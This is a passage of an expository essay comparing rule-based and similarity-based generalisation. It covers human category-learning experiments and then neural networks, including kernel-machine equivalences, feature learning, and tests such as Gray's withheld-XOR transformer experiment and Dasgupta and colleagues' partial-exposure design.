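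How much people rely on rules or similarity may depend on the material and on how long they have been learning. In *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, Rouder and Ratcliff (2006) report that people use rules when the items are easy to confuse and exemplars when the items are distinct. They suggest that learners begin with rules and gradually discover which features tell the items apart, after which they can store individual items and classify new ones by comparing them with those. On this view, Johnny might begin with a rule about long necks and only later rely on the swans he remembers.

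### Are there two systems in the brain?

The psychologist F. Gregory Ashby argues that people have separate brain systems for two kinds of task. In a rule-based task, a condition on a few features is enough, such as "long lines are in category A". In an information-integration task, the learner has to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. For instance, a line might belong to A if its length is greater than its tilt, with each measured on its own scale. *Empirical dissociations between rule-based and similarity-based categorization*, by Ashby and Casale, lists experiments in which the same change affected the two tasks differently.

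| Change to the experiment | Rule-based task | Information-integration task |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | People can learn some categories | No evidence that people can learn |
| Feedback arrives five seconds late | No effect | Learning suffers |
| The two response keys swap places after learning | No effect | Accuracy falls |
| A second task occupies working memory | Learning a one-feature rule takes 350% more trials | No significant effect |
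| A memory test follows immediately after feedback | Learning suffers | No effect |

The pattern makes sense if people learn a rule by holding a guess in working memory and testing it, so anything else that occupies working memory interferes. In the other problem, they seem to learn a link between what they see and where they should press, and the link forms only if feedback comes promptly. Differences in difficulty probably don't explain the pattern, because doing a second task at the same time interfered more with the easier problem. Ashby and Casale add that COVIS, a model with one system for explicit rules and another for procedural learning, predicted all these results in advance.

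Nosofsky and Kruschke replied that a single exemplar system could explain the effect of the second task. If the extra load slowed the learning of attention weights, learning would suffer most on one-feature problems, which require shifting all attention to one feature. Ashby and Casale answered that the versions of ALCOVE that fit the data also predict that people who master a one-feature problem while distracted should have no idea that only one feature mattered. The evidence strongly contradicted this prediction.

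Some of the data are also disputed. In 2010, Newell, Dunn and Kalish ran three modified replications of a related experiment and found evidence that both tasks rely on a single resource. The evidence for two systems in the original data disappeared when they excluded participants who hadn't learned the categories or had done poorly on the second task.

The experiments are better evidence for two ways of learning than for the claim that one of them works by similarity to stored cases. Even if there are two systems, people in an information-integration task might learn which key goes with each region of length and tilt, without remembering any individual line. Nothing in the table shows that they compare a line with lines they remember.

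Researchers still propose single-process theories. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) use a program that sorts cases into a hierarchy of concepts to explain the results of three classic studies. None of those studies involved delayed feedback or a second task during learning, so explaining them doesn't weaken Ashby's argument.

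### Dividing the work

A learner could also combine the two methods. One well-known proposal is RULEX, the rule-plus-exception model that Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993) discuss in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*. The RULEX learner looks for a simple rule, keeps an imperfect one if it works well enough, and memorises the exceptions. In a Type V problem, for example, squares might belong to category 1 and triangles to category 2, except that the small white square belongs to category 2 and the small white triangle to category 1. The learner would store the shape rule and these two exceptions, using memory for cases only to correct the rule where it fails.

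Anderson and Betz built a model that gives memory a larger part. It has a rule route based on RULEX and an exemplar route that searches for a similar past case, and on each trial it takes the route with the higher utility:

utility = P × G − C + noise

P is the probability that the route gives the right answer, G is the value of being right, and C is the time the route takes. The noise sometimes makes the model take the route that is usually worse.

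*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) tests this model on later experiments by Hahn and colleagues, which used the three-part rule described above. Half the new drawings obeyed the rule and half did not, and half of each group resembled the practice drawings. A person who judged by similarity alone would be right only half the time. People made errors on just 5 to 9% of trials, yet they accepted familiar-looking drawings faster than unfamiliar ones.

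When the simulated learner used only the rule, it made about two errors in the whole test and was 5 milliseconds faster on familiar-looking drawings. When it used only exemplars, it was 199 milliseconds faster on those drawings but made 48 errors. A mixture of the two routes could match people who received no feedback. With feedback, however, the model learned that the exemplar route was unreliable and stopped using it, so the model's speed advantage on familiar-looking drawings shrank, while people who received feedback kept theirs. People don't seem to choose between a rule and their memories according to which works better, because the memories affect them even when they don't help.

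### What would make them different?

If people can use rules and similarity together, psychologists need a way to tell them apart. Goodman objected that similarity is empty until someone specifies the respects in which things are similar. His objection applies to psychological theories of similarity as much as to Kuhn's. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, observe that theories of rules have the same problem, since infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labelled cases.

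They also show how easily each notion can be described in terms of the other. For any rule, we can define the distance between two things as 0 if the rule gives the same answer for both and 1 if it doesn't. Someone who groups things by this distance will always agree with someone who applies the rule. On the botanist's rule, a tomato would be exactly as similar to an orange as to another tomato. Conversely, "find the most similar past case and copy its label" is itself a rule.

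Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how the learner matches a new case to what she has stored. Suppose the new case is a large, brown, furry animal that barks and has teeth. If she has stored the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", the animal either satisfies the rule's condition or fails it, and the condition leaves out most of the animal's details. If she has instead stored a particular dog in about as much detail as the new case, the match is a matter of degree, and it can succeed even if the remembered dog was small.

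These two differences, strict or partial matching and abstract or specific content, give four combinations:

| | What is stored is more abstract than the case | What is stored is as specific as the case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Rule | Memory bank that recognises only old cases |
| Partial match | List of typical features, of which enough must be present | Similarity to past cases |

The artificial distance no longer counts as similarity, because it has no degrees and treats different things as identical. The table also shows that the same knowledge can be used as a rule or as a basis for reasoning by similarity. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to the next monkey, or infer from the similarity between monkeys and gorillas that gorillas probably like bananas too.

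This proposal is about what goes on inside the learner. Hahn and Chater insist that someone follows a rule only if a stored representation of it affects what she does. A motorist who stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations meets this standard, while planets, which have no representation of Newton's laws, only move as the laws describe. By the same standard, Hahn and Chater hold that ordinary neural networks use neither rules nor similarity, because no step in the calculation matches the input to a stored rule or case.

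This strict definition is hard to test. The builder rule of Allen and Brooks and a comparison with a typical builder can give identical answers for every animal, even though Hahn and Chater classify them differently. They think such processes would still differ in how easily a learner could modify them, or in how noise affects them. Some patterns of answers are more informative. In experiments, people who learn to press a button longer for larger shapes extend the pattern to shapes larger than any they have seen. They can't be copying their response to the nearest old shape. But a network with a single weight could do the same, so the result counts against similarity without establishing a rule.

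Emmanuel Pothos proposed in 2005 that rules and similarity are two ends of one scale. In his account, a decision is rule-based when it depends on "a small subset of the relevant object properties" (quoted in Ashby and Casale) and similarity-based when most of the properties count about equally. Dasgupta and colleagues' feature-counting definition is close to this one, and it is practical because an experimenter can apply it without first finding out what the learner has stored.

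Bailey, in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, objected that rules and similarity are different operations, however many features they use. He had studied how people know which syllable of a word to stress. A linguist's rule operates on the sounds of that one word, while an exemplar model compares the word with a familiar one stored in memory. If someone sorts paint samples by finding the nearest remembered shade, Pothos would call this a rule because she uses only colour, and Bailey would call it similarity because she compares two shades. Edward Smith suggested that "rule" and "similarity" are graded concepts. In the clearest cases of rule use, the person has an explicit rule, can say what it is, and attends to only a few features. In the clearest cases of similarity, the person matches whole objects without selecting features. Most psychological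 models fall between the two.

Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, called the distinction a false dichotomy. He would reserve the word "rule" for rules that the person can state, since otherwise water flowing downhill would count as following a rule. In his view, even stated rules depend on similarity. Someone whose rule is to put red blocks in one pile and orange blocks in another must still judge which colour a reddish-orange block is more like. This problem goes away only in artificial worlds such as chess.

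The block example is a good objection to the idea that rules always require a strict match. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the distinction, because the person sorting the blocks still ignores their size and shape, and someone who went by overall likeness would not. Hampton's restriction to stated rules is also a problem. If two people sort the blocks identically and only one can explain how, he would have to say that only one of them is using a rule, even if both attend only to colour. He doesn't deny that people learn in different ways, and he describes Ashby's evidence for a division between explicit reasoning and implicit associative learning as "very telling".

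### One calculation that gives both patterns

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asks why people's answers seem to follow similarity in some cases and rules in others. He told eight people that a computer program accepts certain numbers up to 100. He then showed them one or more of those numbers and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

When people had seen only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but rated numbers that seemed more like 16 slightly higher. For example, they rated 8 higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave powers of two ratings near 1 and almost all other numbers ratings near 0, although "even numbers" also fit the examples. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the smallest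 and largest.

Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule, which tells a learner how to update her confidence in each hypothesis when she gets new evidence. A hypothesis h is a set of numbers that the program might accept, such as the even numbers, and |h| is how many numbers it contains. If the examples are random members of the set, the probability of getting any particular one is 1/|h|. After n examples, the learner's confidence in h is therefore proportional to

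prior confidence in h × (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as h contains all the examples, and zero if it doesn't. To find the probability that the program accepts a new number, the learner adds up her confidence in all the hypotheses that contain it.

In a small example, the learner starts with equal confidence in five hypotheses: the powers of two (6 numbers, from 2 to 64), the squares (10), the numbers from 11 to 20 (10), the multiples of four (25) and the even numbers (50). All five contain 16. After seeing 16 as the only example, the learner's confidence is 0.39 in the powers of two, 0.23 in the squares, 0.23 in the range from 11 to 20, 0.09 in the multiples of four and 0.05 in the even numbers. The number 32 is a power of two, a multiple of four and an even number, so the probability that it belongs to the concept is the sum of those three values, 0.53.

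| New number | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0.38 | Less than 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.38 | Less than 0.001 |
| 17 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 87 | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation produces both columns of probabilities, although the first looks like graded similarity to 16 and the second looks like a rule. With four examples, only the powers of two and the even numbers are still possible. The examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times more probable if the set is the powers of two, so the learner becomes confident in that hypothesis. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the difference is much smaller. The range from 16 to 23 contains 8 numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains 10, so the examples are only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times more probable under the smaller range. Many overlapping ranges remain plausible, and the probabilities fall gradually at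 the edges.

Tenenbaum's full model, whose 5,083 hypotheses are mathematical properties and ranges of consecutive numbers, accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A simpler model that ignores the sizes of the sets, and in effect counts the features a new number shares with all the examples, accounted for 74% and did well only when people had seen a single example. Another simpler model, which always uses the smallest set that fits, accounted for 47% because it behaves like a strict rule even after one example. Tenenbaum found the same shift in a word-learning experiment with photographs. People who saw one toy animal labelled "blicket" generalised in a graded way, while people who saw three dalmatians with that label mostly restricted the word to dalmatians.

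This shift is the opposite of the one Rouder and Ratcliff describe, in which learners start with rules and move on to exemplars. But the tasks are very different. Tenenbaum's participants already knew about even numbers and powers of two, and only had to work out which property was relevant. Rouder and Ratcliff's account concerns learners who first have to discover what distinguishes the items. Neither is enough to conclude that people in general start with one method and end with the other.

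Tenenbaum also chose the model's hypotheses partly from earlier analyses of which digits people find similar, and left out sets such as "all powers of two except 32", which fit the four examples even better. The model therefore explains how people move between hypotheses they already have, but not why they have them. It doesn't show what happens in the brain either. One formula could describe people's answers even if two systems produce them, and Tenenbaum himself suggested that separate neural circuits might approximate the full calculation by running something like his two simpler models.

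Rules and similarity are different patterns of generalisation, but one person can show both, and intermediate patterns are common. A change from one pattern to the other is poor evidence that the learner has switched mechanisms, since a single calculation can produce that change. The evidence for separate mechanisms in people comes from experiments that disrupt learning or measure response times. It supports a division between explicit and procedural learning more than one between rules and stored cases.

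## Is every trained network a similarity machine?

A rule and a comparison with examples are sometimes two descriptions of the same calculation. For example, a classifier might multiply each of two numbers by a weight and add the results. It is trained on the point (1, 0), labelled +1, and the point (0, 1), labelled −1. Starting from zero, the weights reach 1 and −1. For the new point (3, 1), the classifier computes 3 − 1 = 2 and chooses the +1 class because the total is positive. Its rule is to choose that class when the first number is larger than the second.

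We can get the same answer by comparing the new point with the two training points. The dot product, a common measure of similarity, multiplies two points position by position and adds the products. The dot product of (3, 1) with (1, 0) is 3, and with (0, 1) it is 1. Multiplying each similarity by the training point's label and adding the results again gives 3 − 1 = 2. The two methods agree for every new point because the weights are the sum of the training points multiplied by their labels, (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1).

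The two descriptions still carry different information. If the training data had been (1, 1) with the label 0 and (1, −1) with the label 2, the weights would also have been (1, −1). The criterion would be the same, but the output for (3, 1) would come entirely from its similarity to (1, −1). Someone who has only the trained classifier can therefore work out its criterion but not which examples it learned from. The dot product is also an odd measure of similarity, because it gives (3, 1) a higher similarity to (6, 2) than to itself (20 compared with 10).

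### Domingos's theorem

A kernel is a function that returns a number for how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine adds up these numbers over the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with a coefficient for each example and a constant b:

output(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The classifier above is a kernel machine whose kernel is the dot product. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proved that networks with many layers also take approximately this form when trained by gradient descent, the usual method, whatever their architecture.

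The kernel in his theorem, the path kernel, compares two inputs by how the network's outputs for them depend on the weights. The gradient ∇y(x) is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the output for x would rise if that weight increased. The dot product of two gradients is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs. The path kernel adds up these dot products over the whole of training:

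K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

The proof follows a single tiny training step. The loss is a sum over training examples, so the shift in the weights is also a sum, with one part from each example. An example's part is its gradient multiplied by −L′ᵢ, where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output for that example. The shift changes the output for a new input x by the dot product of the shift and x's own gradient. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

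final output = initial output − ∫ [L′₁ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x₁) + L′₂ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x₂) + …] dt

Domingos then replaces each L′ᵢ by its average over training, weighted by the dot products that multiply it. The integral of those dot products is the path kernel, and the averages, with their signs reversed, are the coefficients. The result becomes exact as the training steps shrink to zero. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the input, so the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that the formula is exact for linear regression even with steps of ordinary size.

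Domingos concluded that the weights of a deep network are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and that the network produces its output by matching a new case against all of them. He thought this made networks much easier to interpret and cast doubt on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data.

### What kind of similarity?

An ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients, but in Domingos's formula the coefficients and b change with the new input x, as he acknowledged. This is a serious weakness, because coefficients that may depend on x can reproduce any function. For any kernel that is never zero, setting each aᵢ to the desired output divided by K(x, xᵢ) and by the number of examples makes the sum equal that output. We therefore learn nothing about a network from the form of the equation unless we also know where the coefficients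 come from. Courtois and colleagues recommend stopping at the integral, one line earlier in the proof, where each instant of training adds the output of a true kernel machine with its own kernel.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the need for infinitely small steps. They compare each training example's gradient at the start of a step with the new input's gradient averaged over the step. This gives one kernel machine per step, and together these equal the trained network exactly, as long as the untrained network gives the same output for every input. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss, they can merge the steps into one kernel machine with fixed coefficients. They treat the logarithms of the class probabilities as the outputs, so the loss is minus the correct class's output and L′ is always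 −1. The coefficients then hold almost no information, so nearly everything the network has learned must be in the kernel.

That kernel behaves very differently from similarity in the generalized context model, where similarity shrinks towards zero as two cases move apart. In a small problem with three classes, Bell and colleagues found that kernel values did not follow the distance between points, and that in most directions the values rose as the new point moved away from the training data.

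Most networks train on small random batches of examples, using more elaborate procedures than plain gradient descent. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended Domingos's formula to four such procedures, including the widely used Adam, with an error that shrinks with the step size. Their result describes the output averaged over the random choice of batches, so it holds only loosely for any one network. It also assumes smooth functions, but many networks use units that replace negative numbers with zero, which puts a corner in the function.

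Experiments by Guo and colleagues show how training changes the kernel. One network learned to separate points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disc. For several chosen points, the researchers found the 100 nearest training points. The points nearest by ordinary distance came from both classes, but by the end of training, most of those nearest by the gradient kernel belonged to the same class as the chosen point. Another network learned a square wave, which jumps between two values. Inputs on either side of a jump were close together but had very different gradients. Both networks therefore compare new cases with old ones, using a measure that training has adapted to the labels.

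### Fixed kernels and learned ones

How far the kernel moves depends on how training is set up. A small network in which each feature passes through two weights in a row can show both extremes:

output = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

The dot product of its gradients for two inputs is

(a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂′

so the sums of squares set how much each feature counts, as attention weights do in the generalized context model. Suppose that both features are always +1 or −1, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the label equals the first feature. The table shows two training runs that differ only in their starting weights.

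| Starting weights | How much each feature counts before training | First feature after training | Second feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 0.02 | About 2 | About 0.02 |
| a = 10, b = 0 | 100 | 100.02 | 100 |

Both runs end with nearly the same function, since a₁b₁ is close to 1 and a₂b₂ is close to 0. By the end of the first run, the kernel weights the first feature about a hundred times as heavily as the second, a change researchers call feature learning. In the second run, b₁ only has to move from 0 to 0.1, so the kernel hardly changes. This is called lazy training. Extremely wide networks can also train this way, because each of their many weights barely moves. A lazy network is a similarity machine in a strong sense, because its measure of similarity was in place before it was trained on any labels.

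A fixed kernel can sometimes match a trained network. Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, used the gradient kernel of a network with random weights to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, comparing each image with 100 training images. The kernel got about 99% right, which the network itself matched only after training. Calder got a similar result with photographs of birds and cats, but most of that network's layers had already been trained on a large collection of other photographs. Guo and colleagues note that, on harder tasks, leading networks do much better than kernels taken from random weights.

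*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) compared two networks trained to detect glasses in photographs of faces. In one, the first layer was trained, while in the other it kept its random starting weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the network with the trained first layer made fewer errors on new faces. Its first-layer weights came to emphasise the pixels where glasses appear.

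They then built a kernel machine that learns its own measure of similarity, which they called a recursive feature machine. One of the kernels it can use is

K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) / L)

where M is a table of numbers that sets how much each feature, and each pair of features, adds to the difference between two inputs, and L sets how quickly similarity falls. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes the loop. The program fits a kernel machine f to the labels, beginning with an M that counts all features equally. It then computes

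average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples

and uses this, or more often its square root, as the new M before fitting again. The gradients here give the effect of changing the input, whereas those in the path kernel give the effect of changing the weights. Features that strongly affect the output count for more in the next round.

The classifier from the start of the section shows how to read a criterion from M. Its output is x₁ − x₂, so its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, and M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If two points differ by d₁ in the first number and d₂ in the second, the kernel measures their difference as (d₁ − d₂)². The points (3, 1) and (2, 0) then count as identical, because the first number minus the second is 2 for both. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that, for a class of functions that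 depend on only a few directions in the input, one round amplifies those directions and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that ordinary networks learn features in much the same way. In four face-classification tasks, the matrix they computed from the first-layer weights had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the average above. They used the average to examine a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. It was largest for pixels around the eyes, and the network did rely on the eyes more than the lips, which nobody had intended. Accuracy fell by only 3.66% when they gave every test face the same person's lips, but by 27.22% when they replaced the eyes.

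M shows which features matter, but it can miss how they combine. One example is the rule "output 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1". If we code the bits as +1 and −1, the rule multiplies them together. Averaging the gradients over all eight patterns gives an M with equal weight on each bit and zero weight on each pair of bits, which is the same M the program started with. A reader of M would learn that all three bits matter, but not that the output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

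### A truth table with one line missing

This rule is called XOR, and *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses it to build a test that prediction by ordinary similarity must fail. Gray trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict rows of 101 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld one by never scoring the network's output where that pattern occurred.

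Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The table compares it with the other seven patterns, using the generalized context model with equal attention to each cell and a sensitivity of 3.

| Patterns | Cells that differ from 111 | Output | Similarity of each to 111 | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
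| 000 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model gives the right output a probability of only 0.26. Changing any one cell flips the output, so the patterns closest to the withheld one all have the wrong output. Shifting attention between cells doesn't correct this. If a mismatch in the three cells multiplies similarity by r₁, r₂ and r₃, the total similarity for the wrong output exceeds that for the right one by 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃), which is never negative. The same holds whichever pattern Gray withholds. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour voting also gets the missing output wrong, as do standard kernel methods in which similarity falls with the number of mismatches.

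The transformer has a source of information that these methods lack. Gray trained it to predict four steps in a row, using its predictions for each step as the input to the next. If it outputs 0 for a 111, the cells that depend on that value will be wrong at the next step, unless another error cancels the first. Gray scored most of those cells, so a wrong output for 111 raised the loss indirectly. A separate program that solves the resulting equations confirmed that two steps of data always determine the missing outputs, while one step never does.

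Even so, the transformers often failed. Gray trained ten networks on each of the eight patterns for 50 passes through the training data, and only 8 of the 80 succeeded, which meant getting at least 70% of the withheld cases right. On six of the patterns, every network failed. Gray then trained new networks on those six for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 succeeded, some with 100% accuracy. All ten networks succeeded on four of the six patterns, while three of ten succeeded on one of the others and four of ten on the last.

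After 50 passes, average accuracy on the withheld patterns was 10.6%, far below the 50% expected by chance, so the unsuccessful networks mostly gave the answer that similarity predicts. Accuracy on a withheld pattern stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the scored cells right, then rose sharply in the runs that succeeded.

Gray tested how much the indirect signal matters using a different rule. This rule uses five cells and has 32 patterns, eight of which were withheld. When the network passed its predicted probabilities from step to step, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When it first rounded each prediction to 0 or 1, which gives training a much cruder signal about how to correct an error, accuracy fell to 65.5% and one run succeeded. Networks that predicted a single step reached 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common output for the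 withheld patterns. The proof that similarity must fail doesn't cover this rule, so these results are evidence only about the training signal.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The networks never received the missing output, but their training data determined it and their loss depended on it. The experiment shows that a transformer can use such evidence to reach an answer opposite to the one predicted by similarity between the patterns, but not that it would infer XOR from the other seven patterns alone.

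### Can both results be true?

Gray's transformers learned by a form of gradient descent, so Domingos's formula should describe them at least roughly. (Gray used Adam and activation functions with corners, which the proof by Guo and colleagues covers only in part.) The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity. Gray's proofs concern similarity between patterns as they appear in the data, where 111 is closer to 011 than to 001. The path kernel compares gradients, and by that measure 111 could be closer to 001 than to 011.

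For instance, let the kernel be +1 when two patterns differ in an even number of cells and −1 when they differ in an odd number, and code the outputs as +1 and −1 too. All seven known patterns then contribute toward the right answer. Gray points out that designing such a representation by hand would require already knowing the missing output. But a network that isn't lazy changes its kernel as it trains, and the later steps provide evidence about which kernel to use. The later steps also enter Domingos's formula directly, because its sum includes every output that Gray scored. The prediction for a later cell depends on the earlier output for 111, so the two have related gradients, and the later cell can affect the answer for 111 although the patterns look nothing alike.

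A kernel machine can therefore follow a rule exactly, much as Hahn and Chater could turn any rule into a distance. This undermines the conclusion of Courtois and colleagues, who took Domingos's theorem and their own experiments to show that "a network only learns based on similarity". They trained networks to fill in a shape from its outline, one row at a time, which requires keeping track of whether the number of outline points so far is odd or even. One network, whose structure was designed for this task, was trained on rows with 10 outline points and made almost no errors on rows with 20. When they added extra layers, the error on rows with 20 points was about ten times as high as on rows with 10. After other small changes to the structure, training no longer found the correct method. All these networks learned by gradient descent, so Domingos's formula applies to every one of them and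 can't explain why one learned to track odd and even and the others didn't.

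## How do neural networks generalise where rules and similarity disagree?

Researchers usually test a network by training it on a random part of the labelled cases and measuring its accuracy on the rest. A high score doesn't show whether the network applies a rule, because nearly every test case has close neighbours in the training data. For example, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained language models on 70% of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and the models got all the other sums right. A sum such as 50 + 50 has eight neighbours, in which each number differs by at most one. The chance that a random split leaves all eight out of training is about 1 in 15,000, so a learner that estimated each answer from nearby sums could score as well as one that had learned to add.

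Experimenters therefore need test cases where a rule and similarity to the training cases give different answers, and they need to keep such cases out of training.

### Labelling a green circle

Dasgupta and colleagues describe such a test with coloured shapes. Green shapes are "daxes" and purple shapes are "feps", so colour determines the label and shape is irrelevant. After training, the learner has to label a green circle, which it has never seen. The three versions of the test use different labelled cases.

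| Condition | Labelled cases | Answer by the simplest rule | Probability of "dax" by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Dax by colour, fep by shape | 0.50 |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | 0.82 |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | 0.62 |

The last column gives the generalized context model's prediction when colour and shape get equal attention, the sensitivity c is 3 and the two labels are equally common. In the partial exposure design, a learner sees AX, AW and BW and must label BX.

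In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the learner's answer shows which it picks up more easily. People tend to favour shape and would probably call the green circle a fep. Partial exposure adds a purple diamond, which rules out shape as the criterion. The diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle, so it barely affects a judgment based on overall similarity. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62 only because there are now two kinds of fep, each half as common as before. In the zero-shot condition, rules and similarity both favour "dax", so the answer shows whether the learner can use colour at all when the shape is new.

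Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures:

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A learner that ignores shape is equally accurate in the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions, so its exemplar bias is zero. This is true even if it works out its answers from stored cases, as the generalized context model does, provided all its attention is on colour.

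Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the test on learners whose type they already knew. The cases were points in a plane, with one feature on each axis. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had no exemplar bias. The line that stays furthest from all three clusters of training points separates them by the relevant feature alone, although a diagonal line could also separate them. A Gaussian process, a method that predicts from similarity to stored points, had a large exemplar bias, which grew when similarity fell off more steeply with distance. When the researchers gave the linear classifier the product of the two features as an extra input, exemplar bias appeared. It disappeared when they added a penalty that drives unnecessary weights to zero. A small neural network had an exemplar bias between those of the linear classifier and the Gaussian process, and wider networks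 had more.

Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between shape and label, because all the circles are feps. To check that their measure doesn't merely reflect sensitivity to this correlation, Dasgupta and colleagues trained learners on other mixtures with the same correlation. These learners were much more accurate on the test cases. But the check is weaker than it looks because, when the labels are equally common, every other mixture with that correlation contains some green circles, so these learners had already seen the combination they were tested on.

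### Film reviews and blond men

Real data have no daxes, so Dasgupta and colleagues looked for pairs of features in standard datasets. In one experiment, a small LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The distracting feature was the word "film", which is about equally common in both. If the test consists of positive reviews that contain "film", the network never sees the word in training in the zero-shot condition, and sees it only in negative reviews in the partial-exposure condition.

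The LSTM's accuracy was 84% in zero shot and 30.1% in partial exposure, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that it generalises by exemplars. But 30.1% is well below the roughly 50% expected in partial exposure from a learner that weighed both features equally. The reason is that the LSTM learned the presence of "film" much more easily than the sentiment of a review, as its accuracy of only 19.7% in cue conflict shows. A learner that had this preference and went by similarity would also score about 19.7% in partial exposure, while one that followed the rule would score about 84%. The LSTM's score was roughly a sixth of the way from 19.7% to 84%. This is close to the exemplar end, but much of the fall in accuracy came from the LSTM's preference for an easy feature.

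The researchers also trained image networks of many sizes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Across six pairs of attributes, partial exposure never gave reliably better results than zero shot. The difference was larger when the distracting attribute was easier to learn, but some of it remained even when both attributes were equally easy. Network size did not affect the results.

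Blond men are rare in this collection. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network to recognise men and tested it on blond men, none of whom were in its training data. Discarding the blond women from the training data raised its accuracy from 60.22% to 75.12%. When the network had to recognise blond hair instead, discarding the men with other hair colours raised its accuracy on blond men from 49.78% to 68.16%.

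More varied data normally help a learner, but these photographs showed blond hair only on women, and the network used it to identify women. A network that had learned to recognise men by other features could have classified the blond women without any change. Dasgupta and colleagues don't conclude that networks should always follow rules, because a rule that works for common cases can be wrong for rare ones.

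### Learning in training and from the prompt

Chan and colleagues ran the partial-exposure test on transformers and found that the result depends on where the information comes from. Each item consisted of two blocks of 32 numbers, with one block for each feature. To test learning in the weights, the researchers kept the labels of AX, AW and BW fixed throughout training. The transformer then consistently gave BX the label that went with B, as the short rule requires.

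To test learning from the prompt, they trained other transformers to predict the label of the last item in a sequence where every earlier item was labelled. They assigned the labels afresh for each sequence, so the transformer could find the right one only by looking back through the sequence. When a sequence contained AX, AW and BW and ended with BX, the transformer chose A's label and B's label equally often. The sequences also included a third label to distinguish an even split between two labels from random guessing.

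Chan and colleagues regard this training as neutral, because a rule and a comparison with examples would solve the training sequences equally well. However, the last item always belonged to a kind that had already appeared in the sequence with its label, so the transformer could succeed by finding the best match and copying its label. It never had to ignore a feature. When the researchers trained a transformer on sequences that required a rule, it generalised by rule from new sequences too.

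Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, using words for colours and shapes and nonsense words as labels. When colour and shape were equally informative, the model preferred to go by colour, whereas people usually prefer shape. Under partial exposure, it relied on the predictive feature more often than it had relied on that same feature in the cue-conflict condition, so its generalisation was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion generalised almost purely by exemplars. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models pick them up. Their experiments show that suitable training can produce rule-based generalisation from the prompt, but they don't show that training had this effect in the large model.

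"Partly rule-based" means something different here from what it would mean in the earlier paper. Chan and colleagues compare partial exposure with cue conflict, and count any improvement as a sign of a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues compare it with zero shot, and count any fall as a sign of exemplars. The LSTM trained on film reviews scored 30.1% with partial exposure, 19.7% with cue conflict and 84% with zero shot, so it would be slightly rule-based by Chan and colleagues' comparison and strongly exemplar-based by Dasgupta and colleagues'.

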